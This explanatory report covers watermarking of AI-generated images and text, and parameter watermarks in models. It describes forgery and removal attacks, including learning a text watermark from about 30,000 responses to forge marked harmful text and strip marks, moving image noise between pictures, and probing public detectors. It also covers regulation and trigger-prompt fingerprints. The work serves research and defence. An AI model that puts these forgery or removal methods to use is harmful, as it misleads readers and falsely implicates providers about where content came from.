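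*The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models* proves that no binary code of this kind can survive changes to more than half of its bits. An attacker who replaces every bit with a random one changes about half of them and leaves a completely random string. A detector that still reported a mark would also report one in other random strings. For symbols with $q$ possible values, the limit is $1-1/q$, or 75% for four values. The proof holds regardless of the attacker's computing power, even for a detector with a high false positive rate.

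An ordinary edit to an image can introduce more errors than the code can tolerate. In tests, cropping and resizing images marked with Gunn and colleagues' scheme flipped about half the signs in the recovered noise, and the decoder consistently failed, though the images looked intact. Reaching the same error rate in text usually takes extensive rewriting. These results are compatible with Zhang and colleagues' theorem, since a long enough random walk changes more bits than any code can tolerate.

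### Copied marks and reversed meanings

A forger might put a company's watermark on a racist essay to make the company look responsible for it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reject and Report* that forgery can also discredit a genuine photograph by making it test as AI-generated.

Kutter, Voloshynovskiy and Herrigel presented an early forgery method, the copy attack, in January 2000. The attacker estimates the pattern in a marked picture and adds it to an unmarked one, without learning the key. This works when the pattern doesn't depend on the picture. In 2003, three engineers at the watermarking company Digimarc described how to counter the attack by tying the mark to a description of the picture, so that the mark fails the check if someone copies it to a different picture. Google's SynthID-Image makes its mark depend on the content for the same reason.

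Text allows a simpler forgery, which is to change a few words of a marked passage and leave the rest intact. In *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking*, Pang, Hu and colleagues (2024) edited a marked biography of Alan Turing to say that he was an American born in 1950. The z-score stayed at 5.98. They then had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each of many marked texts to make them inaccurate or reverse their meaning. About 94% still scored above z = 4. The researchers read 100 of the edited texts and judged that 92 were fluent and either inaccurate or contrary to the original.

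These results follow from the schemes' robustness. Replacing three scattered tokens in the 200-token passage lowers z only from 5.7 to about 5.5, and the detector cannot distinguish a spelling correction from an added "not". Pang and colleagues also inserted offensive words at random places. They could typically add more than 20% of the original length (40 tokens for a 200-token text) before the watermark went undetected. They could insert more when a scheme tolerated more editing.

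A digital signature can detect such changes. The provider signs the text with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a public one. But any change to the text invalidates an ordinary signature, so removing it is trivial. Pang and colleagues suggest using a signature alongside a robust watermark. Christ and Gunn designed a scheme that combines the two. A public program identifies which part of a text came from the model, and nobody can feasibly write a passage that it wrongly attributes to the model. The scheme also has a secret detector that tolerates edits.

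Many common signatures are about 500 bits long, so embedding one in text at ten tokens per bit, as in the earlier payload example, would take about 5,000 tokens. Gunn and colleagues' image scheme can carry 512 bits in a single picture. But some pixels usually change before a picture reaches the viewer, so the signature has to cover something that survives compression.

*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) presents a signature scheme that accepts text close to something the provider signed and rejects text far from all signed text. The detector can also recover the source text, so in the Turing example the provider could show that its model wrote "1912" and someone else changed it to "1950". The scheme measures closeness by counting changed bits, which, as the paper acknowledges, leaves out many ways of removing a mark. According to the paper, pseudorandom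 codes alone don't prevent forgery in text. Codes with strong guarantees can rule out forged strings, but embedding a string in a language model's output introduces errors that break those guarantees.

### Learning a text watermark from its output

A forger with enough marked text can learn which words the key favours and then write anything with the watermark in it, whereas editing a single marked text limits what they can write. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, showed that this is cheap for several green-list schemes. They collected 30,000 responses from a marked model, for about $42 at ChatGPT's prices in January 2024, and compared how often words followed one another in those responses and in unmarked text from another model. They then made their own model favour the words the watermark seemed to favour.

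Over 80% of the forged texts were of good quality and passed a detector set for a 0.1% false positive rate. The attack targeted a green-list variant that hashes several tokens, which earlier researchers had considered safe. About 10,000 responses gave nearly the same result. The forgery worked equally well for harmful text, which the marked model had refused to write.

The same knowledge also helped with removal. On texts of about 1,000 tokens, the paraphrasing program Dipper almost never removed the mark by itself, but it succeeded in more than 80% of cases when Jovanović and colleagues told it which words to avoid. Jovanović and colleagues showed that a short hash doesn't protect against removal, because an attacker who has learned the lists can both forge and remove the mark. Some earlier researchers had expected that protection, thinking that designers could trade security against forgery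 for security against removal by choosing how many tokens to hash. The conflict that Pang and colleagues found remains, because a robust mark survives a small harmful edit whether or not anyone has learned the lists.

Jovanović and colleagues tested their attack only on schemes that change the model's average word probabilities. The attack depends on a difference between marked and unmarked text, and an undetectable scheme leaves none that an efficient attacker could find. SynthID-Text is somewhere between these two kinds of scheme, since it is distortion-free for a single response but can leave a shared bias across many. The attack's success rates on green lists don't show how easily someone could learn SynthID-Text's watermark.

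A provider can also switch between several keys so that a forger's statistics mix several patterns, though Jovanović and colleagues could still forge marks when the provider did this. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) adds a stricter check. The provider picks one key at random for each response, and the detector accepts a text only if exactly one key matches. Text forged from a mixture of patterns tends to match several keys, so the detector rejects it. With four keys, forgeries of harmful text succeeded as rarely as 1% of the time. The guarantee holds however many samples the forger collects, provided the forger can't tell which responses share a key.

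But using several keys makes removal easier. Pang and colleagues point out that an attacker can request the same text repeatedly and combine the answers, which partly cancels out the biases that the different keys introduce. The provider therefore has to decide whether false accusations or missed AI text is the bigger concern.

### Moving a mark from one picture to another

An image watermark can be forged even if it is undetectable. To check for a watermark in the starting noise, a detector runs the generator backwards to recover that noise, and this step needs no key. An attacker can do the same with a marked picture and reuse the noise. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) shows that a single marked picture is enough to forge Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading watermarks, both on real images and in newly generated ones. The attacker's model can have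 a different design from the original generator. Wang and colleagues found that the same kind of attack works against pseudorandom codes, because the recovered noise contains a valid code string even if the attacker can't recognise it.

One defence against forgery is to make the mark depend on what the picture shows, as SEAL does with captions. SemBind ties the signs of the starting noise to the picture's meaning, so its detector should reject a mark moved to different content. In Wang and colleagues' tests, SemBind's detector still accepted up to 55% of marks transferred to existing pictures and up to 46% of new pictures made from stolen noise.

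Their own scheme, Tripwire-WM, uses a part of the noise that the code leaves free. Each starting number has a sign and a size, and the pseudorandom code determines only the sign. The software proceeds as follows:

1. It chooses the signs as usual and generates a draft picture.
2. A secret neural network summarises the draft's content as a string of bits.
3. The software adds error correction to this summary, encrypts the result and writes it into the sizes of the starting numbers, without changing their overall distribution.
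4. The model generates the final picture from the new noise.

The detector recovers both parts and compares the summary with the picture being checked. If someone has moved the mark to a photograph of a soldier, the summary may still describe the original picture of a lake. The detector then reports a forgery, not just the absence of a valid mark, and the signs identify which generated picture the forger used. If the summary is too damaged to read, the detector gives a separate "unverified" result.

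Wang and colleagues tested attacks by forgers who had the provider's own image model. The detector accepted none of the marks transferred to existing pictures and at most 1.8% of the new pictures made from stolen noise. It accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures at a false positive rate of one in a million. However, the provider has to generate every picture twice and keep the summarising network secret. The threat model also assumes that the forger can't query the detector, so these results don't apply to a public checking service.

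Forgery is harder in some other image generators. *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026) tested watermarking schemes, including BitMark, for models that generate a picture piece by piece. Forgery failed except in some settings where the attacker had access to the model's internals. Forgery worked best on LlamaGen, perhaps because LlamaGen uses only 8 numbers to describe each piece, while the other models use 256.

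### Who should be able to run the detector?

A detector that only the provider can use is little help to a reader who wants to know where a picture came from. But a public detector lets an attacker keep editing marked content until it tests negative, or unmarked content until it tests positive. Pang and colleagues carried out both attacks on text, using a detector that returned its score. The number of queries grew only in proportion to the length of the text.

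A detector that answers only yes or no reveals less than one that gives a score, which can show whether each small change helped. But a yes-or-no answer still helps a forger choose among attempts. When Jovanović and colleagues made five forgeries for each prompt and kept the best, their success rate rose to almost 100%. An attacker can remove a watermark without using the detector, as Zhang and colleagues did with a random walk, but the detector's answers show when to stop.

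Pang and colleagues propose adding a little noise to the score the detector reports. The noise depends on a secret and on the submitted text, so the same text always gets the same result, and an attacker can't average the noise away by resubmitting it. They found this effective against forgery. For images, *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) studies attackers who use the detector to remove marks.

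Rate limits slow attackers. If removing a mark takes 200 checks, a limit of ten a day means one account needs 20 days. Someone with 100 accounts could still finish in a day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. It also hinders platforms and newsrooms that have many files to check. A provider could give verified organisations a higher limit, similar to the restricted access that Young and colleagues describe.

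Public-key signatures solve one of these problems, because the public key lets people check a mark but not create one. They don't prevent removal, since an attacker can edit the text until the signature check fails. Christ and Gunn combine a public signature check with a secret, robust detector, which limits what the attacker learns. Changing a few words may be enough to make the public check fail, so the attacker still doesn't know whether the provider's secret detector would find the mark.

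## Who uses content watermarks now, and what does the law require?

Rijo reports that by May 2026, Google's SynthID system had marked more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, up from about 10 billion items a year earlier. Companies adopted such watermarks voluntarily, mostly for images, video and audio. Since August 2026, European Union law has also required providers to mark AI-generated text. Anthropic and OpenAI announced text watermarks within two months of each other.

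### SynthID outside Google

Nvidia was Google's first partner. According to Google's *SynthID Detector*, the two companies began in 2025 by marking videos from Nvidia's Cosmos models. OpenAI followed on 19 May 2026 by marking images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and added audio on 31 July. It already attached C2PA metadata to its images, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) presents the watermark as a backup for files that lose that metadata. Massin's *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2026) also lists Apple, the voice generator ElevenLabs and the South Korean internet company Kakao as partners.

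At first, only selected journalists, media professionals and researchers could use Google's detection website. Kohli (2026) announced a public version on 7 October 2026 in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. According to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026), anyone who signs in can upload an image, video or audio file, but not text. The site shows whether it detected a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments contain one. It recognises watermarks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. Google deletes each upload after the check but keeps a signature of the file for 24 hours.

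The site's documentation gives no error rates, though Google says the detector does, in very rare cases, report a watermark in a file that never had one. People make about a million SynthID checks a day across Google's tools, including the Gemini app and Chrome. If none of those files had a watermark, and the false positive rate were the 0.1% that Google used in its published image tests, the checks would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day.

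A million checks a day is still few compared with the amount of marked material. The number of items marked with SynthID grew by roughly 90 billion in a year, or about 250 million a day, so there is about one check for every 250 new items. Most viewers will learn that a picture is marked only if the platform that shows it checks automatically. Platforms can't use the public site for this because its terms ban bulk checking by software, but Google has previewed a detection API.

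### Claude's text mark

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models everywhere, using a version of SynthID-Text. By early December, it had extended the watermark to older models, as far back as Claude Opus 3. The watermark also covers supported models that customers use through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. On six of the older models, it may be unreliable if a developer changes the sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how strongly the software favours likely tokens.

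The detector is in private preview. Regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups can apply to use it, as can some businesses that have to check their own Claude output. Anthropic plans to widen access over time.

Claude attaches signed metadata to the files it creates, and anyone can check for it with the tool on Anthropic's page *Check if content is made with Claude*. Anthropic doesn't describe a pixel watermark, so a screenshot of a chart that Claude saved as a PNG would carry no mark.

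Sebastian Raschka asked why Anthropic marks text for everyone when the duty comes from European law. The watermark works during sampling, so the company could switch it on only for European users. Raschka later added a reader's answer that the EU's AI Act covers Anthropic because it offers Claude in the EU and people there may use its output. Anthropic says it marks text everywhere because it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region.

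### OpenAI's change of course

OpenAI had a prototype text watermark in 2022 but still had not released it in 2024. According to BTW Media's *OpenAI’s text watermarking method for detecting AI-generated text*, the company worried that bad actors would get around it and that it could disproportionately affect groups such as non-English speakers. For example, someone who drafts a report and asks ChatGPT to improve the English could come under suspicion.

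OpenAI had found that its watermark was robust to local changes, including some paraphrasing, but not to translation or rewording by another model. A user could also evade it by asking ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words and then deleting the characters. Deleting them changes the tokens that precede each word, so a detector that hashes those tokens no longer gets the values the generator used.

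On 5 October 2026, OpenAI announced a text watermark called textGrain in response to the AI Act. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* that ChatGPT and Codex would begin marking eligible text for users in the EU over the following weeks. API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on for selected models, but it is off by default. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for access to the detector, which OpenAI grants case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, and nothing about the user or the conversation.

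The regional default shows that a company can limit a text watermark by location. This may not satisfy the Act, because a ChatGPT user in New York can produce unmarked text for readers in Paris.

### How textGrain works

Li Xiang, first author on OpenAI's technical paper, explained the method in an interview using a sentence about the weather (樊, 2026, *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*). Suppose the model is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold" next. In Li's simplified version, half of the keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over keys, the chance is still 50%, so the mark is distortion-free in the same sense as SynthID-Text.

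Unlike Aaronson's rule, textGrain leaves part of each choice to chance, and it measures that part as entropy. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a 70–30 choice has about 0.88 bits. The watermark in Li's example therefore removes about 0.12 bits of entropy, while Aaronson's rule would remove the whole bit. The operator sets a limit on this loss, and the software assigns the new probabilities within that limit by optimal transport, a method for efficiently moving quantities from one distribution to another.

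A smaller budget keeps answers more varied but weakens the signal. If all 200 tokens of a passage offered a 70–30 choice, about 140 would be words the key favoured, which gives z = 5.7, as in the earlier green-list example. Real text has far fewer evenly balanced choices. Li also said that settings tuned on English can't simply be transferred to Chinese, because the two languages differ in vocabulary and statistics.

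OpenAI measured detection with the false positive rate set at a target of 1%:

| Text | Share of marked passages detected |
|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | About 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens, unedited | 92% |
| The same, 10% replaced with synonyms | 66% |
| The same, 25% replaced with synonyms | 17% |

Mathematics did substantially worse than psychology. If scores follow bell curves of equal width, the losses from editing are close to what the earlier formula gives for a hash of two or three preceding tokens. OpenAI says textGrain matched or exceeded the other methods it tested, including SynthID-Text, but Rijo found no figures for that comparison in the launch documents. The company plans to open-source the technology, which would let outsiders make the comparison.

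The French AI company Mistral published *Keyrings and TextOrca* on 2 December 2026. The paper describes Mistral's own watermark, which is based on Aaronson's rule and switches among several hidden sets of keys so that answers stay varied. Its detector finds 91–95% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 0.1%. OpenAI's tests used a false positive rate ten times higher, but the two companies tested different models and texts, so the results don't show which watermark is stronger.

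### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Under Article 50(2) of the AI Act, any company that provides a system for generating audio, images, video or text in the EU must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Its methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking into account cost and the state of the art. The article exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

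The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. Systems already on the market had until 2 December.

The Act does not specify a technique. The European Commission's voluntary Code of Practice gives more detail, though following it does not conclusively prove that a company complies with the Act. Anthropic reports that the Code had about 190 signatories by August. According to the publication Indicator, only 82 of them signed the part for providers of generative AI. The rest of the Code covers those who publish deepfakes and certain AI-generated texts.

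The European Commission's Code specifies different marks for different kinds of content:

| Content | Marks required |
|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark |
| Text in a file such as a PDF or Word document | Signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens | An imperceptible watermark |
| Very short text | No watermark |

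Free-form text needs only one mark because it has nowhere to hold metadata. Providers may add fingerprinting or logging, but not in place of the required marks. A provider can use other techniques, or a single one, if it can prove to the authorities that they work at least as well.

Signatories have to test their marks before a system goes on the market and regularly afterwards. The tests cover ordinary changes such as compression, screenshots, cropping, synonym replacement, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. They also cover changes that take the content out of digital form, such as printing and scanning a page or filming a screen. Signatories also test against deliberate removal, copying, regeneration and tampering.

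But the Code sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false positive rate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, companies use their own tests, and the authorities can review the results. A watermark that disappears after a quarter of the words change could therefore satisfy the Code if nothing much better is feasible. This flexibility suits a technology that is still developing, but the public can infer little from a company's signature about how well its watermark works.

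### Free detectors, with an exception for text

Providers have to offer free detectors, and the general public must be able to use them to check any content it may see. Companies with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests, but regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society groups always get free, unlimited access.

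The main exception is for text detectors, which providers may limit to verified experts because the results may be misleading, but only until more reliable methods become standard. OpenAI cited a similar reason for its own limits, "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives".

Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 400 tokens each, 100 of which ChatGPT wrote with the watermark on. At the rates OpenAI measured, the detector finds 92 of those 100 and wrongly flags nine of the other 900. If the cheating students replace a quarter of the words with synonyms, the detector finds only 17 and still flags nine of the other 900, so about a third of its flags are wrong.

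The restriction means that most readers can't check text for a watermark. Stellman (2026) makes this complaint about Claude in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, and also explains why laboratories guard their detectors and keys. The complaint is fair, but a public text detector would give attackers feedback and teachers a score that looks more certain than it is. The Code's compromise makes sense as long as the expert groups actually get access.

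The Code also requires a provider that replaces its detector to make sure the new one still finds marks in earlier content. If the provider shuts down the service without a replacement, it must give the detector to the authorities. Without this rule, a company's closure could leave nobody able to check the files it had marked.

Public detectors for pictures and sound were scarce at first. After the new rules took effect, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 large providers of image, video and audio tools and found that seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other companies had a detector that recognised every test image from its own generator.

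### One check for many marks

A journalist with a suspicious picture doesn't know which generator made it, so may have to try every company's detector. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard way for other software to send queries to their detector and interpret the answers;
- a publicly readable "signpost" in the content that indicates which detector to use;
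- a shared detector that a group of companies runs and others can join;
- another method that works comparably well.

Sending one file to many detectors raises the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent text detectors each have a false positive rate of 1%, a human-written essay has an 18% chance of testing positive on at least one. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%, which would make it miss more watermarked text.

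A signpost avoids this, because software reads it and runs only one detector. But anyone can read the signpost, so an attacker can learn that a watermark is present. This gives up the undetectability that Christ and colleagues proved possible. An attacker may also be able to remove the signpost, even if the watermark underneath survives. Under the Code, the chosen solution therefore must not weaken other watermarks or create new risks of misuse.

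### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act also took effect on 2 August 2026. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users, and covers images, video and audio but not text. China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect earlier, on 1 September 2025, and rely more on visible labels and on platforms:

| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
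| In force | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for existing systems | 2 August 2026 | 1 September 2025 |
| Text covered | Yes | No | Yes |
| Hidden mark | Any machine-readable method that meets the Act's standards; signatories of the Code use watermarks | A hidden disclosure that identifies the provider and system | Metadata required, watermarks encouraged |
| Visible label | Mainly for deepfakes and some published text | Provider must offer users the option | Required for many kinds of content |
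| Checking | Provider's detector, with limits for text | Provider's free public detector | Platforms check the metadata of uploads |

One advantage of China's system is that platforms check files at upload, before their own processing removes the metadata. The check still fails if someone uploads a screenshot instead of the original file.

### What a clean scan leaves open

A scan that finds no watermark is stronger evidence that content is not AI-generated when more generators add a mark the detector recognises. ElevenLabs and Apple are SynthID partners, for example, but neither is among the four companies that Google's public site listed at launch. Images that ChatGPT made before May 2026 have no SynthID mark, and neither do images from generators that use a different system. People can also download an open-weight model and run it without a watermark.

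Let $c$ be the share of AI-made pictures that come from generators a detector covers, and $d$ the share of those that it catches. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, a clean result multiplies the odds that a picture is AI-made by

$$1 - cd.$$

Suppose a picture is as likely as not to be AI-made, and the detector catches 99% of the marked pictures it covers:

| Share of AI pictures covered | Chance that a picture with a clean result is AI-made |
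|---|---|
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 29% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 1% |

Better detection hardly helps when coverage is low. With 60% coverage, even a perfect detector would lower the chance only from 29% to 28.6%. Someone who wants to deceive can choose a generator that adds no mark, so coverage among deliberate fakes may be close to zero. A clean scan would then be almost no evidence of authenticity.

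A clean scan of text is even weaker evidence that the text didn't come from AI. Suppose a passage has a 50% chance of having come from ChatGPT with its watermark on, and someone has since replaced a quarter of the words. A clean result lowers that chance only to 45%. Text from ChatGPT users outside the EU has no watermark by default, so a clean result is weaker evidence still.

OpenAI's public checker for images and audio gives no firm conclusion when it finds neither metadata nor a watermark, and Google's detector gives a similar warning. People may still read "not detected" as "real", especially once they are used to seeing marks on AI pictures.

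### Is the technology ready for a legal duty?

Companies that support the Code have doubts about how much it can achieve. OpenAI endorses the Code's ambition in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026) but asks that it stay flexible enough to reflect the limits of current techniques. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. A May 2026 study for the European Commission was somewhat more hopeful and described existing methods for marking text as promising, though with reservations.

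The Act partly answers this objection by requiring only what is technically feasible, and the Code makes allowances for text. The objection that the rules mainly affect people with nothing to hide is harder to answer. A student who wants to cheat can reword an essay with an unmarked model, while the press officers in Axios' example may leave the mark in place. The exemption for standard editing doesn't fully protect the press officers, because Claude's watermark is on whether the chatbot corrects a comma or rewrites the whole page.

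The case for requiring watermarks is fairly strong for pictures, video and sound. The marks can survive ordinary sharing, the public can check some of them, and much AI-made media comes from people who aren't trying to hide its origin. The law has also made large companies deploy text watermarks that OpenAI had previously decided to withhold, although rewording still defeats them. Text watermarks can help a researcher who studies thousands of passages, but a result from one essay isn't enough evidence to punish a student.

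## How is a watermark put into a model's own parameters?

Training a large model takes weeks on thousands of processors, but anyone who has the file can copy it in minutes. A customer might pass on a licensed copy, or a company might take an open-weight model whose licence forbids commercial use, train it a little further and sell it as its own work. A parameter watermark helps the owner show that a suspect model was copied or derived from theirs.

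An owner who can see a suspect model's weights doesn't need a watermark to recognise an exact copy, because all the weights match. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on new data, makes the comparison harder. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured the distance between the weights of Meta's LLaMA 2 and those of other models. The distance was below 10 for lightly fine-tuned descendants and 115 to 145 for three unrelated models. But it was 189 for Llemma, which also descends from LLaMA 2, so a simple distance can't reliably distinguish descendants from unrelated models.

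### Bits in the weights

Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017), in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, described what they believed was the first watermark for a neural network. They marked an image classifier, a network that assigns each picture to one of several classes. Their method has four steps:

1. The owner picks one layer of the network. In the main experiment, it had 64 filters (small pattern detectors) of 576 weights each. Averaging the filters gives 576 numbers, $w_1$ to $w_{576}$.
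2. The owner draws a secret matrix $X$ of random numbers from a bell curve, with one row for each bit of the message. This matrix is the key.
3. The owner trains the network as usual, but with an added penalty whenever a row gives the wrong bit.
4. To read bit $j$ from a suspect model, the owner multiplies each $w_i$ by the matching number in row $j$ and adds up the results. The bit is 1 if the sum is zero or more, and 0 if it is negative.

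The total loss that training tries to reduce is

$$E(w) = E_0(w) + \lambda E_R(w),$$

where $E_0$ measures mistakes on the network's ordinary task and λ sets the weight of the watermark. If $b_j$ is the bit that the owner wants, the penalty is

$$E_R(w) = -\sum_{j=1}^{T}\bigl(b_j \ln y_j + (1-b_j)\ln(1-y_j)\bigr), \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i X_{ji}w_i}}.$$

Suppose a layer has only three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3, and a row of the key is 0.5, 1.0 and −1.2. The sum is 0.10 − 0.10 − 0.36 = −0.36, so the bit is 0. If the owner wants a 1, $y$ is 0.41 and the penalty is 0.89. Training then raises the first two weights and lowers the third. When the weights reach 0.3, 0.1 and 0.06, the sum is 0.18 and the bit is 1.

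The network can tolerate these changes because it has far more weights than it needs, and many settings of them work about equally well. When Uchida and colleagues embedded 256 bits, the classifier's error rate was 7.97%, against 8.04% without the mark. But changing the weights of a finished network, without retraining it on its task, had raised the error rate to 10.57% by the time all the bits were right. The message also has to be shorter than the list of averaged weights, or the bits start to interfere with one another.

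For a model that has nothing to do with the key, each row's sum is as likely to be positive as negative, and the rows are independent. The chance that it matches all $T$ bits is therefore

$$2^{-T}.$$

This is about one in four billion for 32 bits and about one in $10^{77}$ for 256. Here too, the randomness comes from the key, so the result holds for any suspect model, provided nobody chose the key to fit that model.

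This is white-box verification, which means the owner needs access to the suspect model's weights. The owner therefore can't use it on a stolen model that is available only through an API.

### Secret inputs with chosen answers

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, put the mark in the model's behaviour instead, so that the owner can check it with queries alone. They made a trigger set of 100 abstract pictures, each assigned a random class, such as "automobile" for a swirl of colour. They trained the classifier on the trigger set along with its ordinary pictures, and it then gave the assigned class for all 100. Its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 93.8%, compared with 93.4% for an unmarked model.

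An unrelated model with ten classes has a one-in-ten chance of giving the chosen answer to each trigger. Even a model that calls every abstract picture a frog has this chance, because the owner drew the answers at random. The probability of at least $k$ matches in 100 is

$$\sum_{i=k}^{100}\binom{100}{i}\,0.1^{\,i}\;0.9^{\,100-i}.$$

| Matches required | Chance that an unrelated model reaches them |
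|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2% |
| 30 | About one in 40 million |
| 51 (a majority) | Less than one in $10^{24}$ |

Adi and colleagues' unmarked model matched seven of 100 triggers. An owner who requires 30 matches therefore still has strong evidence if the other 70 triggers stop working. With more classes, fewer matches are enough.

### Secret prompts for language models

Xu and colleagues adapted this idea to models that write text. They wrote ten secret prompts, each a jumble of classical Chinese, Japanese Pokémon names and random tokens, and trained the model to answer every one with the Japanese word for "hedgehog". They mixed 50 ordinary instructions into the training data to keep the model from deteriorating. Marking a model with 13 billion parameters took less than a minute on one processor.

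They marked 11 models and fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction or chat data, which produced 51 descendants. The results depended on how they had embedded the mark:

| Version | What the owner needs | Prompts that still worked after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Secret adapter | The suspect's weights | 100% |
| All weights trained, plain prompts | Queries only | 32–78% |
| All weights trained, prompts written as a dialogue (four models) | Queries only | 75–100% |

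The adapter is a small extra network that the owner keeps private. To check a suspect model, the owner takes its token embeddings, the table that turns each token into numbers, and puts them into the original model together with the adapter. If the prompts still produce "hedgehog", the table came from the marked model. The test checks only the embeddings, which many low-compute kinds of fine-tuning don't change, and this partly explains its perfect score.

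All ten prompts have the same answer, so ten correct answers are not independent pieces of evidence, as they would be with Adi and colleagues' randomly chosen classes. A model that answered "hedgehog" to any gibberish would pass the whole test. In one fine-tuned model, prompts that merely resembled the secret ones produced the answer 36% of the time. Ordinary prompts never did, and an unmarked model is unlikely to give this answer to any prompt, but the owner can't calculate the false positive rate as exactly as for a trigger set with random answers.

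Researchers often call these marks "fingerprints", though others reserve that word for methods that leave the model unchanged. Later designs mostly use triggers that are harder to notice. *CTCC* (2025), for instance, makes the trigger depend on a relation between several turns of a conversation, so no single message contains it.

### Marks for vision models that give no answers

Some vision models, such as CLIP and DINOv2, turn each picture into a list of numbers that describes it. Other developers then build classifiers or editing tools on top. The models themselves have no classes, so an owner can't choose a wrong class as the watermark.

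Chistyakova and Pautov (2026), in *RandMark*, mark these models by hiding bits in their output numbers. They take 1,000 secret pictures and assign each a random 32-bit message. An encoder network combines the picture with its message, the vision model processes the result, and a decoder network reads the message from the output. All three networks train together. If $f$ is the original model, $\tilde f$ the marked one, $m$ the message and $m'_j$ the message decoded from the $j$th of $K$ slightly noisy copies of the picture $x$, the loss is

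$$L = \|f(x)-\tilde f(x)\| + \frac{\lambda}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\|m-m'_j\|.$$

The first term keeps the model's descriptions close to the original ones, so that tools built on them still work. The second makes the message readable despite the noise.

A picture counts as detected if the decoded messages contain no more than five wrong bits on average. If the bits from an unrelated model were fair coin flips, one decoded message in about 18,000 would come that close. Chistyakova and Pautov compared the scheme on DINOv2 with two older methods that identify image classifiers without changing them:

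| Model checked | RandMark | ADV-TRA | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to classify products | 87% | 2% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned to outline food in pictures | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% of weights removed | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| 40% of weights removed | 100% | 9% | 0% |
| Two unrelated models | 0% | 0–1% | 0–1% |

The older methods were at a disadvantage because they were designed for classifiers. The zeros in the last row matter because the encoder also feeds the message into the suspect model during verification, so an unrelated model that happened to pass the message through in a readable form would test positive. Two unrelated models are a small sample for ruling this out.

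Chistyakova and Pautov also calculate limits on both kinds of error. If the owner claims a model only when it passes on at least 750 of the 1,000 pictures, they put the chance of missing a descendant at about one in a million. But their food model scored 75%, exactly at that threshold, so the estimate looks optimistic for demanding kinds of fine-tuning.

### What fine-tuning does to the mark

Fine-tuning is the most likely change to a watermarked model, since people do it for ordinary reasons. Uchida and colleagues recovered all 256 bits of their watermark without error after fine-tuning, both on the same images and on a different set.

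How well a trigger-set watermark survives fine-tuning depends on when the owner adds it. A classifier that learned the triggers from the beginning of training kept nearly all of them after four kinds of fine-tuning on the same task, while one that learned them after its main training could lose many.

Retraining a marked model on a new task does more damage to the watermark. After Adi and colleagues retrained two marked classifiers on another set of pictures, 72 and 62 of the 100 triggers still worked. A third model, which began with 1,000 classes, kept only 24. Those 24 are still evidence of the watermark, because an unrelated model with 1,000 classes would be unlikely to match even one. The retrained models had new output layers, so Adi and colleagues had to put the original layers back before testing them, which an owner with only API access can't do.

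Marks in language models vary more in how well they survive fine-tuning. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that most models kept its marks almost perfectly after fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning on French conversations, none of the secret prompts from Xu and colleagues' method worked on two of three models, and 40% worked on the third. The paper's own scheme, which puts a statistical watermark into the model's answers to certain kinds of prompt, still passed every time. Both papers tested their own designs, so the failures are more informative than the successes. Results from one fine-tuning dataset evidently don't carry over to another.

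### Pruning, rounding, merging and reordering

Pruning sets the least important weights to zero to make a model smaller. Uchida and colleagues removed 65% of the weights in the marked layer without causing any errors in the watermark. When they removed 80%, two of the 256 bits were wrong. Each bit depends on a sum over hundreds of weights, and the smallest weights contribute little to it. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer digits, should do less harm because the rounding errors largely cancel in the sum.

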